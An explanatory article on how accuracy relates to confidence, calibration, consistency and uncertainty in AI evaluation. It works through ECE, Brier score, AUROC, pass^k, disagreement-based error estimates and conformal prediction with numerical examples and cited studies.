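# Accuracy and uncertainty in AI evaluation: whether they move together, and why high-stakes use needs both

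## What accuracy, confidence and consistency measure

Accuracy is the share of questions or tasks that an artificial intelligence (AI) system gets right. Developers usually report it first. It doesn't measure how the errors are distributed or whether a user could tell from an answer that it is wrong. Researchers use separate measures for these properties, and they often ask whether the properties improve as accuracy does.

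Suppose a hospital is choosing between two systems that read chest X-rays, each right 90% of the time. System A misreads all X-rays of small children, which make up a tenth of the total, and reads the rest correctly. System B also misreads a tenth of X-rays, but with no pattern that anyone can find. Over 1,000 X-rays, each system makes 100 errors. The hospital can eliminate System A's errors by sending the 100 children's X-rays to a radiologist. If a radiologist checks 100 of System B's X-rays at random, they will catch about 10 errors and miss about 90. Catching all of them would require checking all 1,000 X-rays, so the system would save no work.

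Real systems are never this clear-cut, but the same contrast applies. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database. Of two equally accurate agents, one may fail on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, which engineers can debug or exclude, while the other fails on a different set each run. In *New Paper*, a shorter account of the same work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails and reliability concerns how it fails.

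Accuracy also weights all errors equally, even though some medical errors do more harm than others. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ovarian tumours, where failing to refer a woman with a malignant tumour for advanced surgery typically does more harm than referring a woman whose tumour is benign.

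### The basic terms

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that stands for the system's probability that its answer is right. Calibration is agreement between that number and the share of answers that are in fact right. In the standard illustration, from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 of every 100 answers at confidence 0.8 should be correct. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the system's answer, $Y$ for the right answer and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration then means

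$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The condition applies to groups of answers, not to a single answer, and it can hold even when $p$ is low. Freiberger (2025) points out in *Talking about truth with ChatGPT* that a model can often be wrong and still express its chance of error accurately. A model can also misjudge that chance even if its answers are often right.

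Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a coding agent that flags possible bugs and attaches a confidence of about 70% to every flag. If 70% of the flags are correct, the agent is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a programmer decide which flags to trust. Good discrimination could make System B usable in the hospital. If B gave low confidence to the X-rays it misreads, staff could send those to a radiologist, as Guo and colleagues recommend for automated diagnosis.

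Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) treats a plain "I don't know" as full abstention, and a reply that declines to answer but then offers a guess as partial abstention. A common rule is to answer only when confidence reaches some threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A fair comparison needs both, because a system that correctly answers one easy question and declines the rest has zero risk but isn't useful. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares the risk of different methods at matched coverage.

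Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task give the same result. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and average a score over all the tasks. If $s$ is the share of a task's runs that succeed, its score is

$$1 - 4s(1 - s).$$

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds on half its runs. The paper's example is an airline agent that approves a refund request on three of five identical attempts. If approval is correct, the success rate $s$ is 0.6 and the task scores only 0.04.

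System A scores a perfect 1 on this measure because it gives the same results on every run, even for the children's X-rays it misreads. System B's score depends on whether it misreads the same X-rays each time, which the 90% figure doesn't show. If B has an independent one-in-ten chance of misreading each X-ray on each run, its score approaches 0.64 over many runs. If it misreads the same scattered X-rays every time, it also scores 1, but the hospital is hardly better off because it still cannot predict which X-rays B will misread.

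Pass^k and prompt robustness are related to consistency. Pass^k is the probability that a system succeeds on all $k$ attempts at the same task. Prompt robustness is whether accuracy holds when a user rewords a request without changing its meaning.

Researchers use the word "uncertainty" for different quantities. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, found that some papers use it interchangeably with confidence, but they define it as how much a model's confidence fluctuates over many trials and tasks. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, define it as one minus confidence. If a model reports a confidence of 0.6 on every trial, its uncertainty is 0.4 by Tao's definition and zero by Abbasli's. It is safer to use "uncertainty" as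 the general word for how unsure a system is and to name the specific measure each time.

Uncertainty also differs by source. It is aleatoric when it comes from the question, for instance when the wording allows several valid answers, and epistemic when it comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, which more data could reduce. Standard calibration measures don't separate the two, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that they need different remedies, with abstention for ambiguous questions and retrieval or further training for missing knowledge. The two sources are often hard to distinguish in generated text, and Abbasli and colleagues use the distinction only as an approximate guide.

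### Three ways to obtain confidence from a language model

An image classifier normally outputs a probability for each label. A language model generates text and has no single built-in number for how likely its answer is to be right, so researchers have to construct one, usually in one of three ways.

One way is to read the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product

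$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text of the answer before it and $n$ is the number of tokens. Long answers get small products simply because they are long, so researchers often take the $n$-th root. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 have a product of about 0.65 and a length-adjusted score of about 0.87.

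Token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is. A model might split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", giving each a modest score although both make the same claim. The score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026) stress in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that an identical answer gets one score after a question alone and another after a prompt that also asks the model for its confidence. Some commercial services do not reveal token probabilities.

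Researchers can also measure confidence by having the model state it. Kim and Kang prompt the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Rabanser and colleagues ask agents for a rating after they finish their task. Hedged wording can replace the number. Tao and colleagues have a separate language model read each reply and score expressions such as "probably" and "might". Stated confidence can be measured for any model that produces text, and it is what users see. But a stated "90%" is generated text, not a readout of the token probabilities behind the answer. A poor result may mean that the model has little information about its own errors or that it expresses that information badly, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the measure mixes the two.

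The remaining way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question several times and see how often its answers match. If seven of ten answers match, the confidence is 0.7. Free-text answers have to be grouped by meaning to decide which ones match, since their wording will vary. The method requires several runs per question, and it describes the spread of the model's answers more than its confidence in any one of them.

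*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives a medical example of an error that repeated sampling can expose. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. Repeated sampling would not expose an error that the model makes every time. A model that had learned the common misconception that Sydney is Australia's capital could answer "Sydney" ten times out of ten, which would give it an agreement-based confidence of 1.0. Agreement is evidence about correctness, but its reliability has to be measured, as with any other confidence score.

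A model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and badly calibrated on another, so a claim about "the model's confidence" means little unless it specifies the signal.

### ECE, Brier score and AUROC on ten answers

This field relies mostly on three measures, all of which need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. For example, a model might give six answers with confidence 0.9, five of them right, and four with confidence 0.6, two of them right. Its accuracy is then 7/10, or 0.70.

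Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after one sorts the $N$ answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. The group at 0.9 confidence has an accuracy of 5/6, or 0.833, a gap of 0.067. The group at 0.6 has an accuracy of 0.5, a gap of 0.1. Both groups are overconfident. Weighting the gaps by group size gives 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.1 here.

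The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

The five right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81. The two right answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the two wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 1.90, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.19, where lower is better. The one confident error accounts for over 40% of the total.

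AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}(\hat{p}_{\text{right}} > \hat{p}_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{P}(\hat{p}_{\text{right}} = \hat{p}_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones makes 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 10 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the two tie in 9. Counting each tie as half gives (10 + 4.5)/21, or about 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so applied literally to these ten answers, it would give 10/21, or 0.48.

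Changing the confidences while leaving the answers alone shows what each measure picks up.

| Confidence on the ten answers | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on six, 0.6 on four | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 on all ten | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 on the six, 0.2 on the four | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

If a system is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 confidence for every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Lowering every confidence by 0.4 ruins calibration but doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The Brier score penalizes both faults. It is also a proper scoring rule, so a system gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. By contrast, anyone who knows a system's overall accuracy can bring ECE close to zero by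 reporting that figure as the confidence for every answer.

ECE has two further weaknesses. First, small samples push it upwards. A perfect match here would need 5.4 of the six answers at confidence 0.9 to be right, and 2.4 of the four at 0.6. The closest possible counts are five and two, so even a perfectly calibrated system could not have scored below 0.08. Second, ECE depends on the choice of bins. If three of the four answers at 0.6 had been right, ECE would be 0.10 with two bins but only 0.02 with all ten answers in one bin, because the overconfident and underconfident groups would nearly cancel.

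### What "do they move together?" can mean

Whether accuracy and these other properties move together is three separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

Accuracy and uncertainty can move together within a single model, which is then less confident on the questions it gets wrong. AUROC measures this directly. A hospital that has already installed a system needs this measurement because staff have to decide which cases to double-check. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) points out that a model whose stated confidence is nearly constant cannot show a strong link between confidence and correctness, no matter how reliable it is.

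We can also compare different models, as a buyer would, and ask whether the more accurate ones have, for example, lower ECE or higher consistency. Each model then counts as one data point, however many questions it answered.

Mixing these two questions can create a spurious pattern. Suppose two models each answer ten questions. One gets six right and always states a confidence of 0.6, and the other gets nine right and always states 0.9. Across the two models, confidence matches accuracy exactly, but within each model, confidence has an AUROC of 0.5. Pooling all twenty answers raises the AUROC to 0.70, only because the more accurate model always states the higher confidence. Statisticians call this general problem Simpson's paradox, which *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) describes as a trend across groups that disappears or reverses within each group.

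Finally, the question can be how raising one model's accuracy through training affects its calibration, its consistency and how often it abstains. Answering this requires comparing the same model before and after a change, because separate finished models also differ in size, data and developer. For example, a round of training might raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 and average confidence from 0.70 to 0.95. The model would make a third fewer errors, but its average confidence, which had matched its accuracy, would now exceed it by 0.15.

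## What accuracy determines mathematically, and what it leaves open

Some links between accuracy and the other measures follow from the definitions alone, so they hold for every system. Accuracy places almost no limits on calibration or discrimination. It limits consistency more, and these limits tighten as accuracy approaches 100%.

### Changing the confidence but not the answers

An image classifier computes a score for each possible label, converts the scores into probabilities and answers with the most probable label. Suppose its scores for three labels are 2, 1 and 0. The usual conversion, softmax, raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives the top label a probability of 0.67. Halving all the scores first lowers this probability to 0.51, and doubling them raises it to 0.87. Multiplying the scores by any positive number keeps the labels in the same order,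 so the classifier gives the same answers with the same accuracy, but its confidence in this example can be anywhere between 1/3 and 1.

Temperature scaling uses this freedom to correct overconfidence. Engineers divide all scores by one number, the temperature, which they choose using labelled examples set aside for this. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried it on a widely used image classifier. They chose the temperature using 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels, and tested the classifier on 40,000 others. Accuracy stayed at 85.14%, while ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.026.

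They then tried a much cruder method, measuring the classifier's accuracy on the 10,000 photographs and reporting that figure as the confidence for every answer. ECE fell to 0.002, lower than any standard method achieved, although a constant confidence has an AUROC of only 0.5. But the Brier score, which they summed over all 1,000 labels, worsened from 0.227 to 0.275, whereas temperature scaling had improved it to 0.220.

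Chidambaram and Ge point out that several influential papers, including early studies of language models, reported only accuracy and ECE, which aren't enough to distinguish the trick from a real improvement. They don't dispute the papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but recommend always reporting a proper scoring rule as well.

Accuracy constrains a language model's stated confidence even less, because the model gives that number separately from its answer. In principle, it could state 1 on every right answer and 0 on every wrong one, for an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 1. With the same accuracy, it could also do the reverse, for an ECE of 1 and an AUROC of 0.

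Accuracy constrains calibration once we also know the model's average confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is at least as large as the gap between accuracy and average confidence, because overconfident and underconfident groups of predictions can cancel in the overall averages but not in ECE. A model that is right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 95% therefore has an ECE of at least 0.15.

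### What accuracy contributes to the Brier score

The Brier score combines accuracy, calibration and a form of discrimination, which a formula can separate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits the formula to Murphy (1973). *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) applies the formula to the case relevant here, whether a system's top answer is right.

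Put all answers with the same confidence in one group. Group $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of the answers, with confidence $p_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and $a$ is the overall accuracy. Each right answer in the group contributes $(1-p_k)^2$ to the Brier score and each wrong one contributes $p_k^2$, so the group's average is

$$a_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-a_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k).$$

The first term on the right is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second is the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability $a_k$ and 0 otherwise. In the next step, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out in full, the average of the second term over all groups equals $a(1-a)$ minus the spread of the group accuracies around $a$. The whole score is then

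$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{outcome variance}}.$$

Resolution is high when some confidence levels go with much higher accuracy than others. It lowers the score, so more is better. For the ten answers in the previous section, seven of them right, the formula gives these values:

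| Confidence on the ten answers | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on six, 0.6 on four | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.210 | 0.190 |
| 0.7 on all ten | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.5 on the six, 0.2 on the four | 0.103 | 0.027 | 0.210 | 0.286 |

Accuracy determines only the outcome variance. This variance is also the Brier score of a system that always reports its own accuracy as its confidence, which makes it a natural benchmark. The system in the last row scores worse than the benchmark of 0.210, so its users would be better off ignoring its confidence and assuming 0.7 every time.

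The benchmark falls quickly as accuracy rises, from 0.21 at 70% accuracy to 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. A model that is right 90% of the time can therefore score 0.09 even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time can match that score only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error by 0.12, and its resolution can be at most 0.21. A more accurate model's lower Brier score therefore doesn't show that its confidence is more informative. ECE can mislead in a similar way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, note that if two models state a confidence of 1.0 on every answer, the more accurate one gets the better ECE and Brier score.

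Resolution is similar to discrimination, but it ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a perfectly reversed classifier. If a system states 0 confidence in every right answer and 1 in every wrong one, its resolution is as high as possible because its confidence completely separates the two groups. Yet its AUROC is 0 and its calibration error is 1. Anyone who knew about the reversal could flip the confidence scores and use them to detect every error.

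### How one average can come from different success rates

Average accuracy leaves consistency open for a similar reason. Let $p_t$ be the probability that an agent succeeds on task $t$ in a single run. *τ-bench* (2024), the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k, treats the $k$ attempts as independent and averages over all $T$ tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^k.$$

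Two agents with 90% accuracy can differ in pass^8, the chance of succeeding at the same task eight times in a row. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of $0.9^8$, or 0.43. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass^8 of 0.90.

The outcome-consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues also separates the two. Their score for a task, $1-4p_t(1-p_t)$, is the same as $(2p_t-1)^2$. The first agent scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. For any agent with average accuracy $a$, the mean over tasks is

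$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2 = (2a-1)^2 + 4\,\text{Var}(p_t),$$

where $\text{Var}(p_t)$ is the variance of the success probabilities across tasks. Accuracy sets the first term. The second depends on how unevenly the agent's successes fall across tasks, which a single average cannot show.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn against computing pass^k from the overall average. They imagine an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Squaring that average gives a 12% chance of succeeding twice in a row on the same task, but the correct figure is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.64, or 19%. When success rates vary across tasks, using the average always underestimates the agent's repeatability.

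The gap can be large over many attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and on all 20 attempts for 47.5% of tasks. If every attempt had independently had a 66.5% chance of success, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only 0.03% of tasks. Most of its successes must therefore come from tasks that it almost never fails. Kimi-K3 was nine percentage points behind on single attempts but 30 points behind on succeeding all 20 times, at 17.6%.

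Evaluators have to estimate each $p_t$ from a limited number of runs, which introduces an error in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task, so its true pass^2 is 0.25, and an evaluator runs it twice. The observed success rate is 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Squaring it gives 0.375 on average, which is too high. *τ-bench* avoids this bias by counting combinations. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeed, its estimate for the task is

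$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With two runs and $k=2$, this equals 1 if both succeed and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25, as it should.

The consistency score has the same upward bias, because it also squares an observed rate. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a true score of 0, but its measured score averages 0.2 with five runs per task, the number Rabanser and colleagues use. The 90% agent's score averages about 0.71 instead of 0.64. Scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

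### Limits that tighten as accuracy rises

If a question has one right answer, two runs can give different answers only when at least one of them is wrong. Two runs that each have accuracy $a$ can therefore disagree on at most $2(1-a)$ of the questions, and they reach this limit only if they never get the same question wrong. The limit is 20% at 90% accuracy, but at 50% accuracy or below it is 100% or more, so it no longer restricts how often the runs can disagree.

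In practice, two runs can differ on far fewer tasks than their accuracy allows. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computer interfaces, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs. The outcome changed on 17.3% of the tasks, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass. With those pass rates, it could have changed on as many as 95%.

Accuracy $a$ also limits pass^k and the consistency score. Pass^k ranges from $a^k$, when every task has the same success rate, to $a$, when the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others. The true consistency score ranges from $(2a-1)^2$ in the first case to 1 in the second.

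| Accuracy | Possible pass^8 | Possible consistency score | Most that two runs can disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.004 to 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 100% |
| 70% | 0.06 to 0.70 | 0.16 to 1 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.43 to 0.90 | 0.64 to 1 | 20% |
| 99% | 0.92 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 1 | 2% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different reliability scores, and in that sense the metrics are independent of raw accuracy, as Rabanser and colleagues describe them. But accuracy limits the range of possible consistency scores. An agent that improves from 50% to 90% accuracy is guaranteed a consistency score of at least 0.64, however erratic it remains on each task. The minimum also rises as accuracy falls below 50%, until an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

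One way to remove the floor is to divide the variance of the success rates by its maximum, $a(1-a)$. Whatever the agent's accuracy, the result is 0 if it has the same success rate on every task and 1 if it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. At 99% accuracy, though, the score would depend on a few failures, and at 100% it would be zero divided by zero.

Higher accuracy also limits how much discrimination can change the error rate. Suppose a system that is right 90% of the time answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident. The 10% of questions it would get wrong could all be in the half it answers or all in the half it declines, so its error rate on the questions it answers could be anything from 0 to 20%. At 99% accuracy, the maximum is 2%, so even useless confidence scores do limited harm if all errors are equally serious.

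At perfect accuracy, repeated runs cannot differ, and AUROC is undefined because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. The system can still be miscalibrated. If it is always right but always states a confidence of 0.6, its ECE is 0.4, and its users would waste time checking correct answers.

Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway, but only for a perfect agent. They call it irrelevant in practice because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. They are right that an accuracy of 70% or even 90% leaves much about reliability to measure. But the limits that accuracy imposes apply well before it reaches 100%, so some of the improvement in a consistency score can come from higher accuracy alone.

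### When disagreement equals error

If two runs or two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the amount of disagreement usually doesn't show how often either is wrong. Two models that each get 10% of the questions wrong could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the disagreement rate between image classifiers is often close to their error rate, near the middle of the possible range.

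Researchers trained pairs of networks with the same design and compared their answers on new images. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks with different training images and different random starting values had an average error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of the test images. Networks that saw the same images in a different order had an error of 33.5% and disagreed on 30.2%. If disagreement matched error, engineers could estimate accuracy on unlabelled data, because measuring disagreement requires no correct labels.

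Jiang and colleagues proved that the equality holds exactly, on average over random training runs, under a calibration condition. Imagine training a very large number of networks by the same procedure. For an image $x$, let $\tilde{h}_k(x)$ be the share of these networks that choose label $k$. This share plays the role of a confidence based on agreement. The condition is

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y = k \mid \tilde{h}_k(X) = q\bigr) = q \quad \text{for every label } k \text{ and every } q.$$

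For example, 80% of the images that 80% of the networks call a cat must show cats, and 10% of the images that 10% of the networks call a cat must show cats.

The proof is short when there are only two labels, say cat and dog. Take all the images that a share $q$ of the networks call a cat. Two randomly chosen networks disagree if the first chooses cat and the second dog, or the other way round, which has probability $2q(1-q)$. By the calibration condition, a share $q$ of these images really are cats, and a random network gets each of them wrong with probability $1-q$. The remaining $1-q$ are dogs, and it gets each of them wrong with probability $q$. The error rate is therefore

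$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q),$$

the same as the disagreement rate. At $q=0.8$, both are 32%. Since this holds for each value of $q$, it holds for all the images together.

The condition can be weakened to require calibration only on average over the labels, not for each one. If even that fails, expected disagreement and expected error differ by at most a corresponding calibration error. This bound was loose in the CIFAR-10 experiments. For the networks that differed in both data and starting values, the calibration error was 0.044, while the gap was 0.012.

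Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. Engineers want to use disagreement because they have no labels, but they need labels to check whether the calibration condition holds, and with labels they could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in the final version of their paper, but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

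Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, even among ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. It was worse overall on a test set that mixed in images from another source. Yet error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which suggests that disagreement is informative in practice for reasons the theorem doesn't explain.

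They also show that the theorem is less surprising than it first appears, because the expected disagreement is the error rate that the networks' combined probabilities predict, and the calibration condition makes that prediction correct almost by definition. An ordinary ECE of zero isn't enough, because it concerns only the top label. Suppose 60% of the networks choose label A and 40% choose B, while the truth is A for 60% of the images and C for the rest. Confidence in the top label is perfectly calibrated, but the networks disagree 48% of the time and are wrong 64% of the time.

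Shared mistakes are the most important failures in high-stakes use. Suppose 80% of the networks call each image in a group a cat, but only 60% of the images show cats. Two networks chosen at random disagree 32% of the time, while the average error rate is 44%. If all the networks make the same mistakes, they never disagree, however high their error rate is.

Jiang and colleagues note that the theorem also covers a single classifier if we draw two answers at random from its output probabilities. A system that always gives the same answer never disagrees with itself, so it can meet the calibration condition only if it is never wrong. System A from the X-ray example, which is perfectly repeatable and right 90% of the time, has an agreement-based confidence of 1.0 on every X-ray and is overconfident by 0.1. If a system makes any errors, making its answers fully repeatable leaves this type of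 confidence score useless for finding them, and its users need another method.

Even without the calibration condition, disagreement between two systems sets a minimum on their average error rate. If they disagree on 20% of questions that each have one right answer, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, so they average at least 10%. Agreement, however high, doesn't guarantee that the error rate is low.

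## Are more accurate models more certain?

Accuracy puts few limits on confidence, so only measurement can show whether more accurate models are also more certain. The answer depends on how researchers measure certainty, which here means how little doubt a model shows, whether or not that doubt is justified. More accurate models usually narrow a question down to fewer candidate answers, though the method itself produces part of this link. Models' stated confidence is only weakly related to their other signals of certainty.

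### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a prediction set, a list of candidate answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The average size of these sets measures uncertainty.

The method needs a model that gives each option a probability, and some held-out questions with known answers. Suppose there are 99 of these. Engineers give each a score that is high when the model found the right answer improbable. The simplest score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the right answer. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th lowest as the threshold. With $n$ questions and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at rank

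$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85. For a new question, the set includes every option that scores 0.85 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.15. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, the set includes the first two, so its size is two.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new question was equally likely to come at any place in the list of 100. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, but it can fail if the questions change. *SConU* (2025) found error rates above the promised level when the test questions differed from the held-out ones.

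The guarantee also holds only on average across cases. In the earlier hospital example, System A misreads all X-rays of small children, which make up a tenth of the total. If its sets always contained the right diagnosis for other patients and never for small children, they would still meet a 90% target.

Set size reflects accuracy as well as uncertainty, because the threshold depends on how often the model is right. A model with 90% accuracy can meet a 90% target with one option per question. If its accuracy $a$ is lower and its sets always include its top answer, they must contain at least $1 + (0.9 - a)$ options on average, since the top answers are correct for only a share $a$ of the questions. A model that cannot distinguish between four options needs 3.6 on average. We should therefore expect more accurate models to have smaller sets before looking at any data.

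### Where higher accuracy came with larger sets

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, argued early on that more accurate language models can be less certain. They tested nine series of open models on five tasks with 10,000 questions each: general knowledge, reading comprehension, commonsense, dialogue and summaries. Each question had four ordinary options plus "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never correct. They used half of the questions to set the threshold for 90% coverage and the other half to test the models.

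They averaged the results of two scores, LAC and APS. LAC is the $1-p$ score above. APS adds an option's probability to those of all the more probable options, so the options in the four-option example score 0.60, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00.

The main comparison covered 11 models with 6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Averaged over the five tasks, Qwen-14B had the highest accuracy (74.0%) and the smallest sets (2.17 options), while Falcon-7B had the lowest accuracy (24.8%) and the largest sets (3.75). Ranking the models from highest to lowest accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them from smallest to largest sets. Only InternLM-7B was out of order, at seventh in accuracy and ninth in set size.

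The rankings differed more on individual tasks. Ye and colleagues highlight four pairs in which one model was much more accurate but had larger sets. Their appendix also gives results for LAC alone, and for both scores after removing the two options that were never correct. The table lists the more accurate model first in each pair.

| Task | Models and accuracy | Set sizes, both scores | Set sizes, LAC only | Set sizes, both scores, four options |
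|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | InternLM-7B 43.7%, MPT-7B 24.4% | 3.63, 3.59 | 3.54, 3.62 | 3.13, 3.75 |
| General knowledge | Qwen-7B 55.2%, Llama-2-7B 45.6% | 3.26, 3.20 | 2.82, 3.05 | 2.78, 3.45 |
| Commonsense | Qwen-14B 91.0%, Yi-6B 76.5% | 2.02, 1.88 | 1.01, 1.53 | 1.54, 1.77 |
| Summaries | InternLM-7B 34.4%, Falcon-7B 24.7% | 4.47, 3.92 | 4.43, 3.93 | 3.69, 3.77 |

Three of the four reversals disappear under LAC, and all four disappear when the two extra options are removed. In the summary task, InternLM-7B's sets were larger than the 3.6 options a model would need if it could rule out only the two extras. Much of its apparent uncertainty came from failing to rule them out.

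APS causes the other three reversals. It scores a model's top option by that option's own probability, so a right answer with a probability of 0.99 gets a worse score than one with 0.60. A model that is often confident and right therefore ends up with a high threshold, which lets improbable options into its sets for other questions. On the commonsense task, Qwen-14B's APS sets averaged 3.03 options and contained the right answer 99.2% of the time, far above the 90% target, while its LAC sets averaged 1.01 options and contained the right answer 91.4% of the time.

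Ye and colleagues average the two scores so that neither has too much influence, and they acknowledge that the choice of score can change a model's apparent uncertainty. But averaging doesn't remove a distortion that affects confident models more than others.

Some reversals remain after these checks. Under LAC, Yi-6B was five percentage points more accurate than Llama-2-13B on general knowledge, but its sets were larger (2.92 options versus 2.73). With only the four ordinary options, Mistral-7B was 13 points more accurate than Qwen-14B on summaries, but its sets were also larger (2.28 options versus 2.04). Across the tasks, higher accuracy usually came with smaller sets, but it doesn't guarantee them on a given task.

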